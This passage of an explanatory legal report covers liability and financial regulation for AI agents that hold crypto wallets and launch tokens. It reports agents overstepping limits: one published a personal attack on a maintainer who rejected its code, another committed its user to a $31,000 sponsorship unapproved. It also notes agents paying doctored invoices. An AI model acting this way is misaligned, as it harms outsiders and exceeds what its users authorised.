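If the agent paid by bank transfer in the UK, the operator could try two routes to a refund. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, examines both using the example of a small business whose agent pays a doctored invoice. One is the rule that banks must promptly refund payments the customer didn't authorize. But customers can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the business authorized this payment when it knowingly let its agent settle invoices.

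The other route is through UK rules that, since October 2024, have required reimbursement when a fraudster tricks people into sending money themselves. Very small businesses qualify, but the rules define the scam as one that manipulates or deceives "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. The business could therefore lose both arguments, even though nobody there intended to pay the fraudster.

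The first argument depends on what the business allowed its agent to do. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients. A business that gave the narrower permission has a better case that a payment to a new account was unauthorized. A recipient allowlist would help prove its case.

American cardholders face similar uncertainty. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A New York enforcement attorney on the panel said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is one official's opinion, but it may indicate where enforcement is heading.

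None of this helps much if the money left a crypto wallet, because no bank sent the payment. The operator would have to sue the launchpad or wallet company and show that it failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as setting a default spending cap. The company would point to its disclaimers. Many US courts also don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract already governs.

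If the claim survived, the court could still reduce the award for the operator's carelessness. For example, if the launchpad shipped its agents without a recipient check and the operator had switched off the spending cap, a court that found the launchpad 70% at fault would award $7,000 of a $10,000 loss. The operator would have a weaker claim against the model provider, which had no control over the wallet, unless the provider had advertised the model as safe for unattended payments.

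### What the EU's new product rules cover

Product liability does not depend on whether the manufacturer was careless. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer owes compensation for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The directive replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

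Much of the directive looks as if someone wrote it with launchpads in mind:

- Software is a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and AI developers are manufacturers. So is a company that puts its own name on someone else's product.
- A manufacturer remains liable for harmful behavior that its product was able to learn or develop.
- An outsider's attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product had a security flaw that made it defective.
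- Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely.
- Terms of service can't exclude or limit liability under the directive.

Yet the operator will probably get nothing under the directive. It compensates people for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for "pure economic loss" alone. Even if crypto tokens count as property, the directive covers only damage or destruction, and the stolen tokens are intact in someone else's wallet.

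The directive might cover an operator's loss if a faulty update erased the only copy of a hobbyist's private key. The software would have destroyed data, and the $10,000 that the key controlled could count as a resulting loss. No court has tested this argument. It wouldn't work for a stolen key, because the directive treats leaks separately from destruction. The directive also excludes data that people use even partly for work, so it might not cover an operator whose agent sells services.

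The programmer's lost contract is a financial loss too. She could claim for a medically recognized psychological injury if the false post made her ill. The defendant would reply that the directive excludes information, such as the content of media files, and that the words, not the software, harmed her.

Anyone who gives away open-source software outside a business is exempt from liability for its defects. A company that builds the software into a commercial product can still be liable for them. A launchpad therefore couldn't escape liability for a failure in its agents by blaming a volunteer's code, but someone who installs a free, noncommercial agent at home may have no manufacturer to sue.

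The change will be gradual. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later update modifies them substantially. EU countries also have to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026. Twelve others had draft legislation.

### The programmer and the false post

A case similar to the programmer's has already happened. Yao recounts that in February 2026 a software maintainer rejected an AI agent's contribution to his project, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The operator had reportedly told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, answer comments and blog about its work, and hadn't read the post before it went up.

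To win a defamation case in the United States, the programmer would have to show that the agent's post made a false factual claim about her, that other people saw it, and that the defendant was at least negligent. The operator is the natural first defendant. Yao would ask how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. The operator would look much worse if the agent had already insulted two people than if it had posted harmlessly for a year.

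But the programmer may know only the agent's handle. The launchpad is easier to find and more likely to have $10,000. She could argue that it was careless to sell an agent that can accuse named people of crimes without anyone checking the post. The launchpad would probably invoke Section 230.

### Whether Section 230 protects a launchpad

Section 230 protects a service from claims over information that somebody else provided, but not if the service is itself "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing that information. X has a strong defense because it only displayed the agent's post. The launchpad's defense is likely weaker because its software helped write the post.

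The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains why the definition is hard to apply to a model's output. The user started the interaction but didn't write the words, the developer built the model but didn't choose the response, and the model that produced the text isn't a legal person.

Two rulings from a federal court in California on March 24, 2026, come closest to the launchpad's situation. Both concerned Facebook and Instagram ads that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks, which the promoters then sold at the inflated price. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg decided both cases, with opposite results.

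In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the false statements in scammers' advertisements. A scammer could enter a message about enormous weekly returns, and the tool would produce advertisements with new text and images. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta".

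In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread scammers' advertisements. Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers had created the fraud and Meta's tools treated all content alike.

The *Bouck* ruling is open to criticism. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a generative tool should count as neutral because it depends on what the user enters and works the same way whether or not the purpose is lawful. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, by contrast, argues that immunity should not apply to a chatbot's output if the false information didn't exist in any form before the chatbot published it.

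Each argument fits a different kind of post. If an operator writes a lie and the launchpad's agent only publishes it at a scheduled time, the launchpad is close to a neutral host. If the operator asks for posts that promise 20% a week and the agent adds details, the case resembles *Bouck*. The programmer's case is worse for the launchpad than either, because the operator of the agent that accused her never mentioned her. Baran and colleagues' argument relies on the user's input, which in her case contained no accusation.

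A launchpad could also argue that another company's model wrote the post. This defense would be stronger if the operator had chosen the model and supplied the API key, and the launchpad had provided only the connection to X. It would be weaker if the launchpad had selected the model, written the agent's hidden instructions and offered a personality called "ruthless market critic".

Other courts may set different limits on immunity. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) notes that in 2024 the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware denied TikTok immunity for recommending a user's dangerous video. Under that approach, a launchpad might be liable for promoting an agent's posts even if it did not help write them. The law firm says courts have yet to settle how to treat new generative AI features.

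A platform that loses immunity can still win the case. In *Bouck*, the judge at first allowed a negligence claim because Meta had allegedly done more than stand by. He also rejected Meta's excuse that automated review had missed the scam, since Meta had chosen to automate the review. Technology & Marketing Law Blog criticizes this reasoning for not addressing when a company "knows" about content its software has reviewed. That question will matter for launchpads too, since few could afford to have people read every post.

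Meta still won. In June 2026 the judge dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, which blocks many group lawsuits brought under state law over false statements in securities trading. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta made the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the securities law. In July the same court rejected two similar cases.

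The programmer wouldn't have this problem, because her case doesn't involve buying securities. The Act probably wouldn't block a token buyer either, since it mainly covers securities listed on national exchanges.

### The token buyer and the ElizaOS lawsuit

The token buyer's case is based on a real one. Eliza Labs' project was known as ai16z before its framework was called ElizaOS. The name was a play on a16z, the nickname of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The project launched a token on Solana in October 2024 and presented itself as an investment fund run by an AI called Marc AIndreessen.

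In its launch statement, which carried the AI's signature, ai16z (2024) promised to operate with "a high degree of autonomy" from its early stages. Token holders could recommend investments, and the AI would track the results and give more weight to people whose advice made money.

The project's notes from a public discussion the next day, ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), were more modest. They report that the bot could already write posts and reply to people without human input, but developers were still building its ability to trade. One goal they list is for the AI to carry out transactions itself, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf."

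On October 30 the crypto news site Protos reported that people operated the agent. The token kept rising and peaked at about $2.47 on January 2, 2025, when all the tokens together were worth more than $2.6 billion on paper. By March it had fallen 92%.

On April 20, 2026, Gorka Pikabea, an investor living in Spain, filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York against Eliza Labs, its founder Shaw Walters, Sebastian Quinn-Watson and the project's decentralized organization. The complaint, as summarized in Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses and made six claims for negligent misrepresentation, unjust enrichment and violations of New York and California consumer law.

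Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* reports that the complaint alleged people had manually operated the supposedly autonomous AI investor. The complaint also accused the project of using Andreessen Horowitz's reputation without permission. Andreessen Horowitz demanded a new name, and the project became ElizaOS in January 2025.

Other allegations had little to do with AI. According to the complaint, Walters said in November 2024 that the project wouldn't create a new coin, even though he was already working on one. An insider allegedly sold tokens just before an announcement. In late 2025 the project exchanged its old token for a new one and increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Existing holders allegedly received only 60% of the new supply, so someone who had owned 1% of the tokens ended up with 0.6%.

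To prove negligent misrepresentation, a victim must show that a business supplied false information without reasonable care and that they suffered a loss because they justifiably relied on it. The ai16z launch statement would have helped a buyer who thought the AI was in charge. But according to the next day's notes, independent trading was still to come, so a buyer who had read them would have struggled to show justified reliance. Judging by the notes, "run by hand" also describes the trading better than the posting.

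The plaintiffs would also have struggled to prove that the supposed deception caused their losses. Protos published its report two months before the token reached its highest price. Buyers either hadn't seen it or didn't care, and if they didn't care, the plaintiffs' case would have been weaker.

The court never decided any of this because the project had settled by early August. The settlement gave a group of token holders the project's remaining treasury and other available funds, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). Walters denied the allegations, saying, "Their claim was ridiculous, but we didn't have the capital to legally fight it." He declared the token dead, began closing the foundation and promised never to attach a token to Eliza again. He kept the intellectual property and plans to continue developing the agent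 software.

The settlement shows that buyers can recover some money from an agent's creators, but perhaps not much. Each $1 million, split equally among the 3,945 wallets, would come to about $253 per wallet before legal fees. Anyone who sued later would be suing a foundation that had given its money away.

The case set no precedent on liability for an agent's own actions. The complaint was about what the founders said and did, and nobody proved that people secretly ran the fund. If an agent had actually chosen the investments and lost everything, the plaintiffs would have had to bring a different lawsuit.

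### Who pays for an unwanted sponsorship

Yao proposes a way to handle cases where the agent did make the decision. His main example comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

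Yao would start with the agent's log, a timestamped record of its instructions, tool calls and approvals. A court would ask:

1. Did a person give the agent an objective?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that objective to the harmful act?
3. Did the act fall within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as commit a large sum, without asking first?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was connected to Heyneman's objective because it was a way to get him into the event, but he hadn't chosen or approved it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. On that view, responsibility should move to whoever built or supplied an agent that could commit to large payments without a spending cap or confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent full authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

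If an agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, Yao treats this as a frolic. The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for designing an agent that could do this without checking first. When a person uses AI as a tool and controls each step, ordinary product liability and negligence rules apply.

The contractor comparison helps explain why Heyneman shouldn't automatically pay, but it doesn't show that the developer should. A human contractor would be liable for their own methods. Yao moves that liability to the developer because the developer set the agent's powers. That is a reasonable policy, but the contractor rule doesn't require it. The rule also doesn't settle whether the businessman could hold Heyneman to the deal.

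Yao's test is also harder to apply on launchpads, where operators often give their agents instructions too broad to exceed. Lobstar Wilde's creator told it to do whatever it wanted. Almost nothing could count as a departure from that instruction, so the test would have to rely on its last two questions. The answers would favor the creator if the launchpad had offered no spending limits, and count against him if it had offered them and he had declined to use them.

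Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent should ask before doing anything irreversible, expensive or likely to affect outsiders, and should show how certain it is of its advice. It should check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and the company should keep records that nobody can alter undetected. If the company's logs are missing, a court could assume they would have hurt its case.

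The logging rule would help all three victims, who otherwise depend on evidence the defendant controls. Yao accepts that people may get used to clicking yes, and that nobody has tested his framework against court decisions.

### Charging whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

Wagman would decide who is liable before anything goes wrong. When an agent stays within its spending authority but ignores what the user wanted, at least five parties might bear the loss: the user, the model provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment company. She suggests that one way to choose among them is to ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

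The idea is an old one in the economics of law. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the losses it prevents:

cost of precaution < (reduction in the chance of a loss) × (size of the loss)

Suppose one agent in 1,000 loses $10,000 each year to a doctored invoice. A launchpad could reduce that to one in 10,000 by adding a default recipient check, which would cost $1 per agent per year and prevent an average of $9 in losses. An operator could get the same protection by reviewing payments, but that would take $50 worth of time. The launchpad would therefore add the check if it were liable for the loss. If the operator were liable instead, neither would act, because the operator would have to spend $50 to save $9.

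Wagman's precedent is the card industry's move to chip cards. Under the industry's rule, whichever party hadn't adopted the chip had to pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. Applying the rule only required checking who had the chip, not investigating who had been careless.

Launchpads could have a similar rule for specific safeguards. A launchpad that left spending caps off by default would pay for thefts that a cap would have stopped, but an operator who turned the cap off would pay instead. Under such a rule, Bankr would probably have borne the loss from Grok's wallet, since it had dropped its own block on Grok's messages. Lobstar Wilde's creator would have borne his own loss, because he could most easily have moved the spare tokens elsewhere.

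The comparison is weaker for bad judgment. No piece of equipment would show whether an agent should have booked a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user could have written a clearer instruction, the developer could have built a better model, and each might claim that the other's fix was cheaper. Wagman proposes a more detailed mandate, which is a signed record of what the user wants. It would include conditions such as asking before any nonrefundable purchase, so some disputes about judgment would become disputes about whether the agent broke a rule.

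Card networks could also impose the chip rule because shops and banks had already agreed to follow network rules. No equivalent body governs launchpads, wallet companies and model providers. Wagman doubts that these companies will write a fair rule voluntarily, because each would like somebody else to pay. The programmer has no say in writing such a rule.

### A duty of loyalty

Some losses come from an agent that works as its provider intended. Suppose a launchpad's agent sends trades to an exchange that pays the launchpad a commission, and this costs the operator an extra $100 a month. The wallet is secure and the operator authorized the trades. A rule about preventing accidents would not cover this loss, because the launchpad profits from sending trades there.

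Wagman therefore proposes a duty of loyalty, modeled on the disclosure and best-interest rules for brokers and financial advisers. Providers would have to follow enforceable standards on whose interests an agent serves and disclose any paid influence. Outsiders could verify that the agent had followed its mandate. She notes that OpenAI takes no share of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch but that its business model could change. Launchpads that collect part of each trading fee already have this conflict of interest.

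An agent's loyalty to its operator doesn't protect anyone else. A perfectly loyal agent might be better at talking strangers into buying its operator's token. The programmer and the token buyer would still need defamation and misrepresentation law, or a separate duty not to deceive the public.

### The cost of making launchpads pay

Heavy liability could help large companies by driving out their smaller competitors. If insurance, legal advice and record-keeping cost $500,000 a year, a company with a million users pays 50 cents per user, while a launchpad with 5,000 users pays $100 per user and may close. Yao also warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or lead companies to move to more lenient countries.

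Users could move too, since someone who dislikes a launchpad's limits or prices can install an open-source agent at home. If that agent fails, the EU directive's exemption may leave no manufacturer to sue. The operator can reasonably accept that risk, but the programmer never chose it, and she would be worse off if the agent that defamed her belonged to an anonymous person with no money instead of a company.

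These objections are more persuasive against unlimited liability than against a rule based on specific safeguards that are easy to adopt. A small launchpad can turn on a spending cap by default about as easily as a large one, but it can't easily guarantee that its agents will never say anything false. Making it pay for omitting the cap, but not for every mistake its agents make, would keep much of the incentive to prevent harm.

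Insurance could cover some of the remaining risk. Yao reports that insurers have begun selling AI liability policies, including one for small businesses, and suggests lower premiums for companies whose agents ask for confirmation and keep good logs. Wagman adds that insurers can price a risk more easily once everyone knows who bears it.

Insurers also need to know how often losses happen, and nobody has reliable figures for agents with wallets. If one agent in 10,000 loses $10,000 each year, the average annual cost is $1 per agent. If one in 100 does, the average is $100. An insurer that can't tell which rate is closer to the truth will charge for the higher one or refuse to sell the policy. Where defendants have neither insurance nor money, Yao accepts that compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would serve victims better than his own framework.

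## When financial law treats a launchpad as a regulated business

Unlike lawsuits, which divide up a loss after it has happened, financial regulation requires some companies to register, get a license or publish information before they take a customer's money. Neither the US nor the EU has a special category for agent launchpads, so a launchpad's duties depend on what it does. A launchpad could need a license for its wallets but not for its posting tool.

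### How launchpads earn money

Launchpads usually charge a fee on trades in agent tokens and share it with the creator. Bankr charges 1.2% on every trade in a token launched through its service. By August 2026 the creator received 95% of that fee and Doppler, the protocol that issues the tokens, received 5%. The split had recently changed. In June, according to HivemindOS, which keeps a copy of Bankr's documentation, Bankr itself took more than a third. On $1 million of trading, the $12,000 fee would divide as follows:

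| Recipient | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | $6,840 | $11,400 |
| Bankr | $4,332 | $0 |
| "Ecosystem" | $228 | $0 |
| Doppler | $600 | $600 |

Bankr still profits from activity by selling a $20 monthly subscription, payable in its own BNKR token, and credits for using language models, which agents can buy with their trading fees. Virtuals takes a direct share of trading fees. Blockworks describes a 1% fee, with 70% going to the creator and 30% to Virtuals, so Virtuals would receive $3,000 on the same $1 million. That fee remains Virtuals' largest source of revenue, according to Fundstrat's *Virtuals Protocol – Growing Agentic GDP Q2 Update* (2026).

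Because these fees depend only on trading, panicked selling generates as much in fees as eager buying. Launching a token on Bankr costs almost nothing, up to the daily limit of 50.

Suppose one token in 100 attracts $200,000 of trading and the rest attract none. A successful token earns its creator $2,280, so each launch earns $22.80 on average, and 50 launches in a day earn $1,140. A creator who spends the whole day on one token and makes it ten times as likely to succeed can expect $228. To match the 50 launches, that token would need a 50% chance of success. These odds are invented, and they would worsen if everyone launched 50 tokens a day, because the tokens would compete for the same traders.

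Base warns that Bankr's feed of new launches is unfiltered and that several tokens can share a symbol. Its sample of the feed includes three launches under the name simstudioai.

Some launchpad settings encourage creators to be patient. By default, Bankr reserves 15% of a token's supply for its creator and releases it over two years, which gives the creator a reason to care about the token's future. Creators can turn this off. Virtuals charges 100 VIRTUAL to create an agent, according to Forkast's *Virtuals Ecosystem Tokenized Agent Revenue Market Dynamics*, so mass launches cost more there.

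### Holding and moving customers' money

Under US law, a business that accepts money, or a substitute for it such as crypto, and sends it to another person or place is a money transmitter. It must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), run an anti-money-laundering program and report suspicious transactions. Most states also require a license. Operating without the required registration or license can be a federal crime.

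FinCEN's 2019 guidance on virtual currency uses four facts to decide whether a wallet company is a money transmitter:

- who owns the value;
- where it is stored;
- whether the owner deals directly with the blockchain or goes through the company;
- whether the company has "total independent control" over the value.

A company that keeps its customers' keys and signs for them is the standard example of a money transmitter. FinCEN treats such a company as having total independent control even if its contract allows it to move money only on the customer's instructions. A launchpad therefore can't avoid registration just by promising in its terms to obey the operator.

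FinCEN doesn't treat a company as a money transmitter for publishing wallet software that leaves the key with the user, because it regards the company as selling a tool. A company generally isn't a transmitter either if it holds one of the two keys needed to spend and the customer holds the other. State law can be broader. California's Digital Financial Assets Law defines control to include the power to block a transaction indefinitely, which might cover a company that can refuse to sign but can't spend alone.

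### Who controls a Bankr wallet

After the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr said of the wallet that it "doesn't custody it or hold keys". Base also calls the wallet that Bankr gives an agent "self-custodied". But Privy, which supplies the wallets, describes them in its *BankrBot case study* as server wallets "managed on behalf of the user". Users authorize Bankr's bot to execute transactions for them. BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer that emptied Grok's wallet.

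Bankr may be right that it has no keys, but a company without a key can still be able to make the company that holds it sign. Applying FinCEN's test therefore requires a closer look at how the two companies' systems connect.

Three of the four facts are fairly clear. The user owns the tokens, they sit at a blockchain address whose key Privy's servers manage, and the user gives orders to Bankr instead of dealing with the blockchain directly. The fourth is whether Bankr could make Privy's servers sign a transfer the user never requested. Bankr looks like a company that holds its customers' money if its own login to Privy is enough to get a signature, but more like a messenger if each signature also needs an approval that only the user can give.

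The Grok theft is some evidence for the first answer but doesn't prove it. Bankr's software moved the tokens without any person's approval, but a message came from the account, so the theft doesn't show that Bankr could have moved them without a message. An investigator would want to know who holds the credentials that trigger a signature, whether the user can cancel them, and whether the user can take the key elsewhere.

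Privy's status depends on the same details. If it signs whatever Bankr sends and never acts alone, it could argue that it supplies technology to Bankr and doesn't serve Bankr's users. Each company might then say that the other is in control.

### Arranging trades

Under the main US test, in the Securities Exchange Act, a broker is anyone "engaged in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the account of others". Brokers generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The definition covers only securities, so helping people trade a joke token usually won't make a launchpad a broker.

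Bankr also deals in assets that are clearly securities. It offers tokenized stocks, which are crypto tokens that represent shares in a company and which the SEC counts as securities. Bankr has 200 tokenized stocks and exchange-traded funds on one blockchain and 13 tokenized stocks on another, including Tesla and Nvidia. Users can pair a new token with a tokenized stock. Traders then buy the new token with that stock, and the creator earns part of the trading fees in it. An agent that trades in one of these pairs is therefore trading securities, even if its own token was created as a joke.

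On April 13, 2026, SEC staff described a type of trading software that a company could offer without registering as a broker. The SEC's *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration Of Certain User Interfaces* (2026) covers websites and apps where the user specifies a trade, such as the asset, amount and price, and the software turns it into code. The user then signs the code with a self-custodial wallet. To qualify, the company has to meet a dozen conditions and avoid nine activities. These matter most for launchpads:

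- The user must start each transaction and be able to change any default settings.
- The company can't recommend investments, encourage specific trades or exercise discretion over them.
- The software must follow objective rules that the company discloses in advance and outsiders can verify.
- The company can't hold or have access to users' funds, execute trades or route orders.
- It can charge only the user, and the fee can't vary with the product or the trading venue.

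The fee may be a percentage of each trade, even though the SEC has long treated such fees as a "hallmark" of a broker, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026). But a launchpad that takes a cut of trades in its own agents' tokens and nothing on other assets would struggle to call its fee neutral. Bankr's current split is easier to defend on this point than the June split because it gives Bankr no share of those fees.

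WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) calls the SEC staff's statement the clearest acknowledgment so far that software for user-directed trades from self-custodial wallets isn't automatically a broker. But companies can't rely on the statement much, because it has no legal force, the SEC's commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved it, and it expires in April 2031 unless the SEC acts sooner. Baker Botts' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration* points out that the statement also leaves open whether a company must register as an exchange and how the law treats custodial wallets.

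Bankr's wallets might fall outside the SEC staff statement regardless of what the agent does. SEC staff regard a wallet as self-custodial only if neither its provider nor the trading software has access to the private key, "encrypted or decrypted". Privy manages Bankr's wallets on its servers, so they might not qualify even if no Privy employee can read a key. A launchpad could therefore pass FinCEN's control test while using wallets that SEC staff would consider custodial.

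### Whether an agent can choose its own trades

SEC staff did not mention AI agents in the statement, so applying it to them is a matter of analysis, not official guidance. Much depends on how specific the operator's instruction is:

| Instruction | Who chooses the trade | Does it fit the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy $100 of tokenized Tesla stock at $400 a share or less | The operator | Probably, with extra checks |
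| Buy $100 of it every Monday if the price fell 5% the week before | The operator, through a fixed rule | Arguably |
| Earn 5% a month by trading tokenized stocks | The agent | Almost certainly not |

A language model may interpret even the simplest instruction differently on different days, which is hard to reconcile with objective rules that outsiders can verify. A launchpad could solve this by having the model fill in an order form, which ordinary code would check and the operator would confirm.

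The weekly rule is less certain. The operator has chosen the stock, the amount and the trigger, and the statement allows people to set their preferences in advance. But the examples SEC staff gave are settings such as maximum fees and acceptable price changes, and they don't include standing orders to buy.

With the last instruction, the operator chooses only a goal. The agent decides what to buy, how much and when, which is the kind of discretion the statement forbids. Requiring the operator to approve each trade would be a good defense against theft, but it wouldn't fully solve this problem. The operator would then start each transaction, but the agent would still be recommending it, which is investment advice and not a neutral service.

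A launchpad could reply that the agent belongs to the operator, so its choices are the operator's own. People who trade for themselves aren't brokers, whatever software they use. The Ninth Circuit similarly treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the user's tool, though under a computer-crime law. This argument is fairly strong for an OpenClaw agent that runs on its operator's computer and sends complete orders to a separate trading app. The app's owner has no part in choosing the trades and may not know that software chose them. The argument is weaker for a hosted launchpad that supplies the model, writes its hidden instructions and gives it the trading tools.

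A launchpad that doesn't qualify under the staff statement is a broker only if it meets the Exchange Act's definition. WilmerHale cites a federal court in New York that found that earning commissions didn't by itself make a company a broker when it neither performed key trading functions nor made investment recommendations. That ruling would offer little help to a launchpad whose agent picks and submits trades. Such a launchpad might also be an investment adviser, a separate category for businesses paid for advice on securities, and the staff statement offers no protection against that.

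A separate regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures. It has allowed one crypto wallet company to connect users to derivatives markets without registering as an introducing broker, according to Katten's *SEC Outlines Time-Limited Path Forward for Crypto User Interface Providers*. Bankr now lets eligible customers trade futures through their Coinbase accounts, but it can't assume that permission given to another company covers an AI chat service.

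### Issuing and promoting a token

A token sale can fall under securities law even if the token isn't a share or a bond. Under the Howey test, established in a 1946 Supreme Court case, people buy a security when they invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts. Anyone who sells one has to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. Klungness and Rosenthal conclude in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto* that using software to raise money from US investors in this way is likely to count as a securities offering too.

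In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC explained how they apply the test to crypto. They sorted tokens into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, stablecoins and securities, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC and CFTC Release Interpretation on Application of Federal Securities Laws*. Joke tokens, or meme coins, are collectibles. Their value comes from supply and demand, not anyone's management, according to Katten's *The SEC and CFTC Provide Crypto Clarity*. But Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* explains that a token that isn't a security can still be sold as part of an investment contract if buyers rely on the issuer's promises to do "essential managerial" work.

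DebtReliefBot looks like a meme coin. The ai16z token was closer to an investment contract, because its creators presented the project as a fund with an AI manager. Arguing that an AI's work isn't the effort of other people would have been a weak defense, since human developers were building the AI and promised to improve it.

The SEC and CFTC's approach gives issuers "a perverse incentive to disclose less" before a sale, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC/CFTC Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026). An issuer who makes no promises is more likely to stay outside securities law, even though buyers then know less. Agent tokens complicate this strategy because the agent may keep posting. If it tells followers that the team will add features and buy back tokens, it could make the promise its operator avoided. The interpretation's categories don't determine whether the agent's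 posts count as the issuer's statements.

The launchpad's role matters too. It looks less involved if the operator chooses the token and the launchpad only runs the software. Bankr gives agents more help than that through its Token Strategist plug-in, which evaluates an idea against "five market forces", sets up how fees are distributed and carries out the launch. If a token launched this way turned out to be a security, Bankr would find it harder to argue that it had merely provided a tool.

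Meme coins aren't exempt from other laws. Klungness and Rosenthal note that US consumer protection law still prohibits false claims about what an AI agent can do. If a token is a security, anyone its issuer pays to promote it has to disclose the payment.

### How the EU's rules differ

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) brings most of these activities under one law. Companies that provide crypto services to clients in the EU need authorization from a national regulator, and the last grace period for existing companies ended on July 1, 2026. Tokenized shares fall under the EU's older securities rules instead.

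| Activity | What MiCA covers | What it could mean for a launchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Holding crypto | Safekeeping or controlling clients' crypto or the means of access to it | It could need authorization if it manages users' keys |
| Arranging trades | Executing clients' orders, or receiving them and passing them on | A chat service that takes orders could qualify |
| Choosing trades | Managing clients' portfolios at the company's discretion | A hosted agent with a broad goal comes close |
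| Offering tokens | Most public offers, with exceptions for small ones | The person making the offer may need to publish a white paper |

MiCA's definition of custody covers control over the means of access to crypto, without requiring that control to be total or independent. Bankr's statement that it holds no keys would therefore help it less in the EU, at least if its login to Privy can produce a signature. MiCA also has a category for the agent that trades toward a 5% return, but it is hard to determine whether the launchpad is managing the money or the operator is doing so with rented software.

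Token offers that raise no more than €1 million over 12 months don't need a white paper, a document that describes the token, its issuer and its risks. This would exempt most agent tokens. But anyone making a public offer in the EU must generally be a company or other legal person, so a hobbyist who launches a token from a personal X account may break the rules even if the sale raises only €500.

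MiCA does not cover services that operate in a "fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". A company that hosts agents and takes customers' orders could hardly claim this exclusion, even if it sends the trades to a decentralized exchange.

MiCA also bans buying a token, praising it publicly and profiting from the price rise without disclosing the holding. Many agents would readily promote tokens this way. The ban covers tokens that trade on an authorized platform or for which someone has requested admission to one. A token that trades only in a Uniswap pool may not qualify, so the ban could miss the small, thinly traded tokens that are easiest to manipulate.

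### The CLARITY Act and other proposals

Congress has considered replacing part of this patchwork. The Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act would split oversight of crypto between the SEC and the far smaller CFTC and give the CFTC most of the control, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Supporters want rules that don't change with each president. Critics think the industry prefers the CFTC because it would supervise crypto less closely.

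Two parts of the bill matter most for launchpads. According to Cahill's description of the version that a Senate committee approved in May 2026, section 301 would sort trading protocols by whether they are decentralized, which would help determine which ones escape regulation. Title VI would protect developers of decentralized finance and wallet software from some securities and money-transmission rules when they perform specified technical functions.

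A company that publishes a toolkit or wallet software could benefit from Title VI. A hosted launchpad has a weaker claim if it can make a customer's wallet sign transactions, because it does more than write software. The bill would therefore make Bankr's custody arrangements more important.

The bill is close to failure. The House passed a version in 2025, but on September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49–50 against ending debate on whether to take the bill up (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026). The motion needed 60 votes. The bill was still pending in mid-November, when *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reported on efforts to revive it. It expires on January 3, 2027, and Democrats, whose senators led the opposition, won control of the next Congress in November (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY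 Act Die on January 3?*, 2026).

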